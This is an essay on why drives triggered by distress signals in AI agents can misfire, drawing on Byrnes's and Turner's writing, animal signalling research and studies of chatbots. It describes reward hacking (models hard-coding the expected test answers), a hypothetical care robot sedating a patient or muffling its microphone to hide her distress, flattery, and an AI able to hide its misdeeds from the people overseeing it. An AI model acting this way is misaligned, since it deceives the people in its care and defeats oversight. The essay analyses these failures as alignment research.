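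Language models also exploit scores that don't come from people. In programming tasks, a model may pass automatic tests by writing the expected answers directly into its program. Like the robot that sedates Mia, it produces the result being measured without altering the measuring instrument.

The parallel with a distress-triggered drive is limited, however, because approval ratings differ from distress signals. People usually choose whether to give a rating, but they often cry without meaning to. The chatbots had no built-in drive; ratings shaped their behaviour during training, and most of the chatbots were not trying to relieve anyone's suffering. The experiments by Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who may be easier to fool than real ones. A chatbot also can't sedate anyone or tape over a microphone, so its main ways of hiding distress are false reassurance and flattery.

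In each case, the score depended on a visible reaction at one moment, and the model learned to produce the reaction without earning it. The reaction doesn't have to be approval for this to happen, so the mechanism does carry over to distress signals.

### Does a trained agent want reward at all?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the assumption behind much of this argument, that training an agent with reward necessarily makes it value reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without finishing its task over finishing its task without reward. Such an agent, if rewarded for eating pizza, would rather receive the reward than eat the pizza.

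Suppose that during training the robot refits Mia's splint, comforts her when she is lonely, and never touches its microphone. The reward strengthens whatever led to these actions, which could be a desire for Mia to be well. Someone then offers the robot a choice between a future where Mia is well but a fault makes the detector report constant crying, and one where she is in pain and the detector reports nothing. A robot that wants Mia to be well would choose the first, even though it would receive much less reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner would choose the second, but they defined it as an agent that maximises reward, so their results can't show that training would produce such an agent.

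Byrnes replies that agents that keep learning also unlearn desires that no longer predict reward. He thinks this happens to people throughout adult life. For example, someone who finds a favourite activity completely miserable might try it once more, but probably not ten times. A robot could lose its desire for Mia to be well in the same way.

Suppose a cushion falls on the robot's microphone while Mia is crying. The robot had expected muffling the microphone to be as bad as ignoring her, with a value of −10, but the actual result is −1. If each experience moves its expectation 30% of the way to the result, the expectation rises to −7.3 after one accident and −5.4 after two. Refitting the splint is worth −6, so after the second accident the robot prefers muffling the microphone. It can develop this preference by wanting things that recently turned out well, without an abstract desire for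 reward.

A robot that could foresee this might avoid it. If it wants Mia to be well, it has a reason to keep cushions away from its microphone, just as someone who cares about his family has a reason not to try heroin. This defence works only if the robot recognises the risk before the experience changes what it wants, and it doesn't protect against accidents.

Turner and Byrnes may also have different systems in mind. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it to predict the consequences of its actions. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would predict consequences and plan with them. Such an agent could work out, without trying it, that tape would silence the microphone. Whether it would then want to use the tape depends on what its planning aims at, which Turner and Byrnes disagree about.

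Turner's objection applies much more strongly to tampering that an agent has never tried, such as rewriting its own code, than to concealment that earned reward during training. A robot that got a better score each time it calmed patients with comforting lies would learn to lie to them even if it had no concept of reward.

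## Could others exploit the drive by feigning distress?

If crying gets help from an agent, people have a reason to cry when nothing is wrong. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says of human sympathy that someone whose wellbeing you care about can likewise manipulate you with the emotions they feel or, if they act well, the ones they project. A robot with a signal-triggered drive would be easier to manipulate than a person because its drive responds only to the cue.

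Suppose Mia whimpers over her wrist at a cue strength of 0.5, while her housemate Leo howls at 0.9 because he wants the robot to fetch him a beer. With k at 10, the robot gains 5 by quieting Mia and 9 by quieting Leo, so it fetches the beer first. A stronger drive widens the gap. If Leo does this often, Mia has a reason to howl too, and then loudness no longer shows who needs the robot more.

Byrnes adds that people also have a strategic reason to make themselves really feel things. Leo could work himself into real misery over the beer, and then the robot would go to him even if it had a perfect lie detector.

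### When do signals of need stay honest?

Biologists have studied this problem in animals. John Maynard Smith modeled it as a game based on the story of Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century statesman who, wounded in battle, gave his water to another soldier. In the game, Sidney can't see how thirsty the soldier is, only whether he asks for water. In the invented numbers below, the water is worth 10 to a thirsty soldier and 2 to one who isn't.

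| Rule | Thirsty soldier's gain from asking | Other soldier's gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is free | 10 | 2 |
| Asking costs 3 | 7 | −1 |
| Asking is free, but the soldier minds Sidney's loss as if it were a loss of 3 to himself | 7 | −1 |
| Asking is free, but a soldier who wasn't thirsty pays a penalty of 3 | 10 | −1 |

When asking carries no penalty and nothing else restrains the soldiers, both ask, so Sidney learns nothing from their requests. Under each of the other rules, only the thirsty soldier asks.

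The best-known explanation of honest signals is that they burden the signaller. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the peacock's tail as the classic example, since only a fit bird can grow one. But honest signallers bear this burden too, and Maynard Smith's model showed that it isn't always necessary. In a recorded interview, he said he hadn't expected the model to show that signals can be reliable without this burden when the two sides want the same outcome.

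Punishment can also keep signals honest. Some sparrows have a badge of feathers that signals fighting ability, and other sparrows attack or exclude a bird whose badge is misleading. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest without burdening the sender, even when interests conflict, provided that deviating from honesty would harm the sender. They used this to explain why people can trust signals that take little effort, such as speech. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) cites a more limited result for the Sir Philip Sidney game, that punishment promotes honesty when signalling burdens the sender little and the conflict of interest is moderate.

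A distress-triggered drive has none of these protections built in. Crying on purpose takes a good actor little effort. Shared interest may work within a family, where Leo would perhaps stay quiet if he knew Mia's splint had slipped, but a stranger who wants the robot's time may not care who else it would have helped. Punishment requires somebody to find out who was faking.

Science News' *Gimme, Gimme, Gimme!* reports that begging for food uses less than 1% of a chick's energy, although it may also attract predators. The signal is still partly honest, because chicks that have missed a meal beg more. When researchers placed fake tree swallow nestlings beside loudspeakers, the parents tended to offer food first to the one whose speaker played a hungry chick's calls.

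Chicks also adjust their begging to whatever gets them fed. Hilla Kedar and her colleagues fed hand-reared house sparrows only when they begged at a certain intensity, and the chicks learned to beg at that intensity within hours. People living with a care robot could presumably learn which displays of distress it responds to. They could also tell others, and the same displays would work on every robot with the same drive.

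### How a cuckoo gets itself fed

A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and within hours of hatching the chick pushes out the host's eggs. The foster parents, often reed warblers, then feed it about as much as they would feed four of their own chicks. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, studied how one chick gets so much food.

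Researchers first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size was enough to explain how much food reed warblers bring it. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo into reed warbler nests, and the warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the chick played a cuckoo's begging calls, the parents fed the chick as much as a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect, so one cuckoo evidently sounds like a brood to the parents. A lone warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, a brood about 3.6 times a second, and a cuckoo 5.6 times a second.

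*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains why a cuckoo chick calls so fast. Reed warbler parents decide how much food to bring from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together show need more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by calling fast. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in the interview *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that cuckoos have no special trick and "just tap into the existing rules". Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks instead display bare patches of skin on their wings that look like extra mouths.

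A robot with both a camera and a microphone can still be fooled if it averages the two cues. Someone in real distress might score 0.6 on both. Leo, who is faking, can reach the same average with a face that scores only 0.2 and a howl that scores 1.0. If the robot used the lower of the two scores instead, Leo would get 0.2, but a person with facial paralysis who was screaming in pain would get close to 0.

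The cuckoo chick is an imperfect example of feigned need, because it really is hungry. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that its begging varied with its hunger and that it grew at about the same rate as a brood of four warblers. The parents are deceived about whose chick it is, and the victims are their own young, which are already dead. A robot could make a similar mistake if a person in real distress demands help that somebody else needs more.

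This kind of exploitation has limits. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) tested barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Playing cuckoo calls at their nests did not make them bring more food, and the males brought less. Ordinary chicks also have less to gain from exaggerating than a cuckoo, because a chick in a brood of four makes all the extra effort of calling faster but shares the extra food with its siblings, whereas a cuckoo gets all of it. Someone alone with a care robot would likewise not have to share any extra care gained by exaggerating distress.

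### Telling real distress from feigned

Feigned emotion does differ detectably from real emotion. UBC Okanagan reports that in a 2012 study led by Leanne ten Brinke, 31 Canadian undergraduates described on video something wrong they had really done, showing either genuine or fabricated remorse. Coders examined nearly 300,000 frames. Those faking remorse showed a wider range of emotions, and their negative expressions were more often followed by another emotion, while sincere speakers' faces more often returned to neutral.

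These are average differences found by coding the videos frame by frame, so they don't show that an ordinary observer could spot a faker. The students also had little at stake. In her dissertation, *Darwin the detective*, ten Brinke compared sincere and deceptive emotional pleas by 78 people in television footage, where the deceivers had strong reasons to lie.

In *All Tears Are Crocodile Tears*, Dawel, Wright and colleagues (2019) showed 140 people from the general population genuine or posed facial expressions. Participants low in the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, reported more arousal and more intention to help when distress was genuine than when it was posed. Participants higher in these traits showed a smaller difference or none, and were worse at judging whether distress was genuine. The effects did not extend to happiness, anger or disgust.

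The result supports Blair's idea that distress has a special role in psychopathy more clearly than the pooled scores for recognition accuracy do, though it comes from a single study that measured intentions to help, not actual helping. It also suggests that most people's sympathy includes a partial check on whether distress is real. The formula −k × C has no such check, and because most recognition tests use posed photographs, a detector trained on them would learn to respond to imitations. People who pose for researchers are not trying to get anything from the viewer, so the study can't show how well the human check works against a determined liar.

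Wrongly suspecting someone of faking distress also does harm. In *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, people who watched videos of crying felt less connected to criers they thought were pretending, and were less willing to have them as friends, colleagues, neighbours or babysitters. This happened whether or not the crying was fake.

### What a check would cost

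Suppose a robot meets 1,000 displays of distress, of which 100 are feigned. An engineer adds a check that catches 60% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 20% of the genuine displays.

| | Genuine displays | Feigned displays |
|---|---|---|
| The robot helps | 720 | 40 |
| The robot turns the person away | 180 | 60 |

The check rejects 60 fakers and 180 people in need, so three out of four rejections are mistakes. At this rate of feigning, the check is worthwhile only if helping a faker is more than three times as bad as abandoning someone in need. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is worthwhile when more than 25% of displays are feigned. If abandoning someone in need is five times as bad as helping a faker, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

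Reed warblers face a similar choice about eggs, because a warbler that throws out a suspicious egg sometimes throws out her own by mistake. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) gives the average number of her own eggs she would have left. If she accepts every egg, she keeps 4 when there is no cuckoo and none when there is one. If she tries to reject cuckoo eggs that closely resemble hers, she keeps 3.6 without a cuckoo and 1.75 with one. Rejecting therefore loses 0.4 eggs without a cuckoo and saves 1.75 with one, so she does better on average by rejecting when the chance of a cuckoo exceeds 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75), or about 19%.

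Cuckoos use only about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain. In Davies's experiments, the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but they rejected 56% of such eggs after the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

An engineer could copy this by checking only displays that come with another sign of fraud. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 displays accompany a request for money, and 80 of those are feigned. Checking only those 150 would catch 48 fakers and turn away 14 genuine people, while checking all 1,000 would catch 60 fakers and turn away 180 genuine people. But the advantage would shrink once fakers learned which requests prompt a check.

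The robot could also check twice and refuse only people who fail both times. If the errors were independent, it would catch 36 fakers and turn away 36 people in need. In practice the errors would often be correlated, because someone who shows pain in an unusual way is likely to fail both checks for the same reason.

Adding a penalty for failing the check would discourage fakers, as in Sidney's game, but it would also punish some people in genuine distress. Even if the penalty stopped all feigning, the check would still reject 20% of genuine displays, so the only people punished would be genuinely distressed.

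### Emotional appeals to language models

People can already try displays of distress on chatbots. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how six commercial models responded to users who wanted encouragement for a rash decision, such as leaving a secure job with little to live on. Some users described their situation neutrally, and others gave the same facts with signs of distress.

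On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' endorsement of the decision averaged 18.6 for neutral users and 31.5 for distressed ones. A longer conversation without emotion had no reliable effect compared with a single message. Distress reliably raised endorsement in five of the six models, including two of the companies' most advanced ones. In the sixth, Claude Opus 4.8, endorsement fell from 10.1 to 6.9, a change that could be due to chance. Shin and colleagues observed that this model treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution.

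The researchers invented all the distressed users, so the distress was always feigned, and most of the models still gave way. They did so by agreeing with the user, which could hurt someone who really was desperate and took the advice. A program that responds to distress by saying whatever soothes it can therefore harm honest people as well as reward dishonest ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models tested, scored all the answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the six, rescored them, the effect of distress was about as large. Two human coders' ratings averaged about 24 points higher than Gemini's, but largely matched them on which answers were more encouraging.

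Other findings are mixed. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports that emotional framing shifted the behaviour of small language models on tasks that required them to follow a rule. Some of its messages also told the model that breaking the rule was acceptable, so emotion may not explain the whole shift. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional statement usually changed accuracy only slightly, and that stronger emotion made little difference. The effect varied between tasks, models and emotions. Emotional prompts may change accuracy less than they change advice, because a question with a correct answer leaves less room to please the user.

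*EmoRSS* (2026) concerns the opposite problem, in which emotion in a message makes a model refuse a harmless request. If a model treats distress as a sign of danger, an honest person who shows distress gets less help. So the effect of distress on a chatbot depends on how the chatbot was trained. The studies show that feigned displays can change what an artificial system does, but we can't infer from them how strongly a robot built to respond to crying would react.

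### Concern for things that may not suffer

A robot can waste its help even when nobody is trying to deceive it. If an actress weeps in a film that Mia is watching, the robot's detector picks up the crying, and the easiest way to end it is to switch off the television. A crying doll could keep the robot away from Mia for an afternoon. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about a powerful AI that cares so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it gives them resources people need.

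Byrnes calls such cases false positives and gives the real example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot he believed was sentient. Byrnes thinks Lemoine was mistaken. He takes no side on whether insects are sentient, but says that if they aren't, people who campaign for their welfare are wasting time and money. He uses "false" relative to what the designers hoped for, so whether concern is misplaced depends on a prior view about who can suffer.

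Chatbots are harder to classify than teddy bears because they can produce the cues themselves. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that some language models wrote increasingly distressed replies as users kept rejecting their answers. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral phrases such as "Okay", the replies didn't become more frustrated, even on puzzles that had no solution. This shows that rejection triggers the display of distress, but not whether the models suffer. Training a model to stay calm wouldn't settle that either, since it might remove only the display.

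Companies could also profit from such displays. *How Human is AI?* (2026) notes that simulated emotion can make users think a chatbot really cares, and that one application advertises a "companion who cares". A company could go further and make its companion seem hurt whenever a user tried to cancel the subscription. A household robot that responded to distress cues might then try to stop the user from cancelling.

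A detector for human crying would respond to anything that resembles it, including the doll, the film and a chatbot with a sobbing voice, but would miss animals that can't cry. A better-informed agent could learn that a doll has no feelings. People still disagree about what the evidence shows for insects and chatbots, so the agent's designer would have to decide how much weight to give a display of distress without knowing whether anything is suffering.

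## Can a drive follow the harm and not its outward signs?

A drive triggered by distress signals fails when the signal is missing, suppressed or faked. An engineer could give the agent more signals to watch, or base its reward on what it believes about people instead of what it observes. Other options are to add a second motive, or rules that don't depend on how anyone feels.

### Adding more cues

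Suppose a robot has separate detectors for faces, voices and posture, and each misses half of all harms. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of harms. But all three depend on the victim showing outward signs of distress. If they all miss the same harms, together they miss 50%, the same as one detector alone.

Real detectors would fall in between. Suppose victims show no outward signs in 40% of harms, and in the other 60% each of three detectors independently misses one harm in six. Each detector misses half of all harms, but together they miss 40.3%. Adding more detectors of the same kind would never bring the figure below 40%. A channel that doesn't depend on expression, such as a blood-oxygen monitor or a record of drivers' meal breaks, would help much more. If it independently missed half of all harms, the combined figure would fall to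 about 20%.

More detectors also raise more false alarms. If each of three detectors wrongly reports distress in 10% of harmless scenes, and their errors are independent, a robot that reacts to any one of them will react wrongly in 27% of those scenes. Requiring two to agree cuts that to 2.8%. But if each detector independently catches half of all harms, this rule also catches only half, no more than a single detector would. Checking for feigned distress involves the same trade-off.

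Sedation defeats all three detectors because it suppresses the signs of pain in Mia's face, voice and posture. Adding more cues of this kind therefore barely changes the robot's incentive to conceal her pain.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

A belief-based drive still punishes the robot after the door has closed and it can no longer hear Mia crying. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives an extreme example of how far such a drive can reach. A supernatural being called Omega offers him a button every day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, pressing it would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. No signal from the aliens could reach him, and nobody would ever find out.

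Byrnes would refuse the tenth offer because thinking about the aliens' suffering gives him a displeasure as immediate as stubbing a toe. An agent whose reward depended only on visible results would learn to keep pressing, since pressing is always rewarded. A reader replied that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing too, and that most decent behaviour comes more from fear of punishment and dependence on others than from compassion. Byrnes agreed, and said he was claiming only that such compassion is possible. The example shows that a reward can depend on harm to unseen victims, but it doesn't show how to build one that does.

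A belief-based drive can also remove the robot's reason to look away. Suppose the robot is in the next room and thinks there is a 20% chance that Mia's splint has slipped, which would put her welfare at −0.8, and an 80% chance that she is content, at 0.3. Her expected welfare is 0.08, so with a drive strength of 10 the robot's reward is 0.8. If it checks, its reward is −8 a fifth of the time and 3 the rest of the time, which also averages 0.8. Checking therefore doesn't lower its average reward, and if the splint has slipped, the robot can refit it, which adds 11 to its reward, minus a penalty of 6 for acting. With the signal-triggered drive, each look lowered the robot's reward on average.

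This works only if the robot forms its beliefs impartially. Suppose it phones a neighbour who always says that everyone is fine. An impartial reasoner would ignore the answer, but a robot that accepted it would raise its reward from 0.8 to 3 while nothing changed for Mia. According to *Social drives 1*, people do much the same when they talk themselves out of sympathy.

An engineer could train the agent's beliefs only for accuracy, so that pleasant beliefs have no advantage as they form. But the agent would still choose where to look and whom to ask. A system trained to predict its own observations can also learn to predict very well what the neighbour will say without learning anything about Mia.

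### Finding an emotion inside the agent

A belief-based drive needs access to the agent's estimate of how someone feels, but a learning system stores what it has learned as unlabelled patterns of activity. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways to label the patterns that represent this estimate.

One way to make a drive follow the harm itself is to give the agent human-like emotions and a copy of the mechanism by which the brain uses its own feelings to read other people's. But the agent would start by assuming that others feel as it does. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The boy beams with gratitude when the adult gives in, although the adult has said he doesn't care. People correct such mistakes when they notice them. A robot that felt nothing when dropped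 might have to learn that being dropped hurts babies.

This approach also needs a detailed model of how human emotions work. Nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. He suggests that a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, along with a lot of work to interpret it, might be enough. A model of emotions would also help the other two approaches.

Another approach is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI. The agent would watch many people, perhaps on YouTube, and form its own concepts of emotions because they help it predict what people do. Programmers would then find those concepts and label them. Byrnes tentatively prefers this approach but worries about what happens to the labels as the agent keeps learning.

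Another option is for programmers to build the emotion concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects that this idea is incoherent. Listing the emotions is easy, but each one has to connect to countless sights, sounds and situations, and those connections can only be learned.

Recent work on language models gives the interpretability approach some support. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each is a pattern of activity, called an emotion vector, whose strength the researchers can measure. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the vectors become active when a text depicts a character showing the corresponding emotion. They also track the model's reaction as a user describes an increasingly dangerous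 situation. Vectors for positive emotions correlated with the model's preferences, and artificially changing the strength of these vectors changed those preferences.

A system trained largely on human writing can form emotion concepts without anyone building them by hand. Researchers can find these concepts, and they affect the system's choices. This is most of what the interpretability approach requires. However, the vectors respond both to characters in a text and to situations that users describe, so a reward function would need another signal to identify whose emotion is represented and whether that person is real. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag provides part of this information.

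In an example from Anthropic, a user writes that everything is terrible, and the "loving" vector becomes active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. That vector seems to reflect how the model is about to respond more than how the user feels. An engineer who wanted to reward the model for the user's welfare would need to find a different pattern.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary by Stanford neuroscientists, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. Byrnes expects future systems to learn much less from imitating people, so they may not form the same concepts.

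Measuring a concept is easier than using it as a reward, because once reward depends on a vector, training favours anything that raises the reading, including changes inside the model unrelated to its beliefs about people. Even a perfect reading would cover only harm that someone feels.

### When should correction stop?

Labels raise a further problem because an agent keeps learning after it receives them. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not her desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes her want to do it again. A useful agent has to keep learning about the world, so Byrnes's dilemma about when to stop updating concerns only whether labels should keep changing what the agent wants.

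Suppose engineers rate video clips of patients, and the ratings train a robot's reaction to each kind of scene. Sedated patients look peaceful, so the engineers rate those clips 3. The robot's reaction to sedating someone who is in pain starts at −8, and each rating moves it 30% of the way to 3. It goes to −4.7, −2.4, −0.8 and then 0.4, so it is positive after four ratings. The engineers never meant to approve of sedating people in pain. They could correct this mistake, but new drugs and devices would keep producing scenes in which the ratings don't match the harm.

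If the engineers stop the ratings before that happens, the robot's reaction stays attached to "Mia is in pain" as the robot understood it that day. The robot keeps learning about nerves, drugs and moods, and a year later it may think in terms of dozens of bodily states that nobody rated. Byrnes thinks an agent in this position might form preferences almost at random, or dislike everything unfamiliar. It might also build new concepts that it has no feelings about, and end up indifferent to people.

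Byrnes thinks this problem is easy to underestimate. If someone asks you whether a strange new way of life counts as "human flourishing", you consult your own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend smoothly to new cases. An agent that had learned to want "human flourishing" without having human social instincts would have no similar sense to consult. Byrnes once outlined a plan that involved finding that concept inside an agent and making it a very strong, permanent desire, but he has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023.

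Stopping the learning early may not work either, because the robot may learn the wrong thing first. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Similarly, a care robot might learn to want Mia to look comfortable before it learns to want her to be comfortable.

Stopping can also make a mistake permanent. Byrnes cites the writer Scott Alexander's idea of a "trapped prior", a strong expectation that keeps experience from correcting it. Someone terrified of spiders can meet harmless ones thousands of times without becoming calmer, because the fear itself makes every meeting unpleasant. A robot that came to believe dolls suffer could be just as hard to correct.

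A learner that pauses its learning only while nobody is present, like the predictor in Byrnes's theory of the brain, can still be misled by how the people in front of it look. One reader of *Perils* objected that talk of too much and too little correction suggests a happy medium, whereas "we have both problems simultaneously".

Byrnes's preferred plan postpones part of the problem by having the AI only read, think and talk to people, so that it doesn't create new technology before anyone has thought about the consequences. He concedes that hard thinking alone could change the AI's concepts. A reader of his *Notes* suggested an agent that predicts where a change to itself would eventually lead and could object, "Oh, we shouldn't do that, it'll lead to torture, and torture is bad." This would guard against gradual corruption as long as the agent still understood torture as we do when it made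 the prediction.

### Approval as a second motive

None of this would stop the belief-based robot from drugging Mia into euphoria, which would still gain it 7 after it had refitted her splint. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this kind of behavior in people. They can get a weaker version of that reward just by imagining that a friend, or someone else they admire, thinks well of them. Byrnes suspects that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and that this is what pride is. A robot with such a drive would imagine Mia discovering the drug in her tea, and if the thought of her anger was worse than −7, it would not drug her.

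However, once the drug took effect, Mia would not be angry and might adore the robot. If its reward depended on how she eventually felt about it, drugging her would be rewarded through both approval and sympathy. Byrnes expects an AI that wants people's immediate approval to flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. So the check works only if the robot cares what Mia thinks now, before the drug, or cares what kind of robot it is.

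Human drives can do this. Some people take pride in living in a way that Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would approve of, and Byrnes points out that this gives them no reason to brainwash the cartoon character. The question is whether an artificial agent would develop the same kind of pride or would only want real people to react well.

Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether this motive would survive a large difference in power. He noticed that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it could make plans that were practically impossible to discover. If the robot gains 7 by drugging Mia and would lose 20 if she found out, the fear of discovery deters it only when the chance of discovery exceeds 35%. A robot that prepares her food and answers her phone could easily lower that chance. If pride made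 the robot lose 20 for the act itself, it would be deterred whatever the chance of discovery.

On reflection, Byrnes decided that his honesty comes mostly from pride. He worries about being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that some motives do survive extreme inequality, "but it's not automatic".

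The human evidence is mixed. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that breaking a norm stays uncomfortable for a while even when nobody could find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would still feel nervous. But he also explains that powerful people end up among flatterers because they choose their company and the people around them especially want to please them. He offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample to the idea that power corrupts, since in his view Lee stayed sane and humble through 30 years of considerable power in Singapore. One example doesn't show how common this is, and a robot caring for people who depend on it would seldom hear frank disapproval.

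Engineers could at least choose whose approval counts, by training the robot to recognise particular people on video. If they chose the hospital's managers, though, Mia's objections would affect the robot only when the managers shared them.

It is also uncertain whether a desire for approval is enough to make an agent follow norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* partly supports Byrnes's view, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history and so helped to pass norms on. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a more specialised set of mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If people need these mechanisms to follow norms, an engineer who copied only Approval Reward might build a robot that wanted approval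 but was not especially inclined to follow rules.

Byrnes's favourite candidate is a pride that starts from a dislike of being confused. He thinks that in people like him this dislike grows into pride in working out the truth and sharing it, even when it is unwelcome. This might also help with the weakness of the belief-based drive, because a robot that hated being wrong about Mia would have a reason to distrust the cheerful neighbour. But Byrnes isn't sure how the dislike turns into pride in people, and he admits combining it with copied social instincts looks like "a crazy and convoluted solution".

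### Rules, consent and asking

A rule can apply to the agent's own actions, which the agent can usually observe better than its victims' feelings. "Never move a client's money without her agreement" would stop the pension adviser on the day of the transfer, two years before his client cried. A rule requiring consent also covers the man with the antidepressant in his drink, because he refused the drug, however cheerful he is afterwards. Asking can reveal pain that a face doesn't show, as when a patient with facial paralysis rates hers from 0 to 10.

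The table compares these methods with a drive that rewards the agent for what it believes people feel.

| Harm | Belief about feelings | Rule or consent | Asking the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers have no time to eat | Covers it if the agent thinks about the drivers | Covers it if a rule requires breaks | Helps |
| A client's pension disappears | Covers only the distress she will feel later | Covers it | She doesn't know yet |
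| Dirtier fuel causes twenty extra asthma attacks | Covers it as an estimate | Covers it if there is a limit on pollution | Nobody knows which patients to ask |
| A customer insults a smiling waitress | Covers it if the agent understands why she smiles | Few rules apply | She may say she is fine |
| A premature baby is in pain | Covers it | Parents decide for the baby | Impossible |
| Someone drugs a man's drink against his wishes | Misses it if he feels better | Covers it | Helps only beforehand |

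Rules fail when the people who wrote them haven't foreseen a case, or when the agent can describe its act as something else, as the adviser did with "rebalancing". An agent that still wants what a rule forbids will also look for the nearest alternative. If the rule bans opioids in tea, it may try another drug. A reader of *Perils* compares this to a man whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. His dislike of the smell doesn't stop him from planning to wear a mask, because the mask keeps the dislike from arising. An agent could avoid feeling a dislike of breaking rules just as easily.

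A robot that had rules but no concern for people would also resemble the psychopath of Blair's theory, for whom hitting is wrong only while a rule forbids it. If somebody changed the robot's rule against hitting, nothing else would stop it from hitting people.

It is easy to get consent that isn't informed or free. The pension client might sign a form that she doesn't understand, and Mia might agree to something because she depends on the robot. The robot could also keep asking. If Mia had a 20% chance of giving in each time, she would have a 67% chance of agreeing at least once in five requests. An engineer could make the first refusal binding, but that would make it harder for Mia to change her mind. And some decisions affect too many people for consent to work. If each resident of a city could veto anything that slightly worsened the air, almost nothing could happen.

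An answer to a question is also a signal that people can fake or suppress. Leo can claim to be in agony, and the waitress can insist that she didn't mind. Asking also helps only if the listener gives weight to the answer. Patients whose pain is underassessed in American hospitals, for example, can already rate it themselves. A robot rewarded whenever Mia said she was fine would have a reason to ask in a way that made her say so.

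These methods still improve on a drive alone, because they fail in different cases. The pension transfer breaks a rule before anyone suffers, while an insult hurts a waitress even if it breaks no rule. But as with the three detectors, a single self-serving belief can defeat all the methods if one agent interprets the rules, words the questions and estimates the feelings. Someone other than the agent would need to control at least one of them.

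### Should the drive copy a human one at all?

Byrnes's main argument for starting from human drives is that they sometimes work. If people can bring about a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI could too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. Copying a familiar kind of mind also lets engineers use human experience to predict what will go wrong. He adds that the idea is easy to explain and sometimes appeals even to people who want faster AI development.

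His own objection to it is that human compassion depends on many parts that happen to work together in human conditions. He has an imagined pessimist ask whether such a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" would remain stable after huge changes in power and technology, and once the AI could modify itself.

One reader of *Perils* objects that human drives have a poor record. The reader writes that until the eighteenth century "almost nobody had any issues with slavery", although many people saw slaves suffering every day. That is an exaggeration, since the slaves themselves objected, but sympathy did not move most slave owners to free anyone. The reader thinks wider concern comes mostly from culture and argument, which language models absorb from text, and would rather "a being with the morality of Claude Opus" ruled the world than a randomly chosen person.

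Byrnes replies that today's language models are basically fine because they learn by imitating people, but he expects later systems to depend more on reinforcement. He also thinks that arguments for helping distant strangers persuade people by appealing to compassion they already have. Both points are plausible. Culture may explain why concern now extends to people whom earlier generations ignored, though the arguments may have moved people only because of an innate drive. But Byrnes's reply depends on a forecast about how developers will build AI. If they keep relying on human text, the case for copying brain circuits is weaker.

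Another reader thinks Byrnes expects too much of the reward function, since even "gene editing" can't guarantee that a baby becomes the next Nelson Mandela. This reader proposes teaching an AI much as people raise children, before it becomes too powerful. Byrnes agrees that training matters, but doubts that any training could make up for a bad reward function. He points out that identical twins have similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country. But both twins start with a working set of human drives, so this evidence doesn't show how much a good upbringing would do for a mind that started without them.

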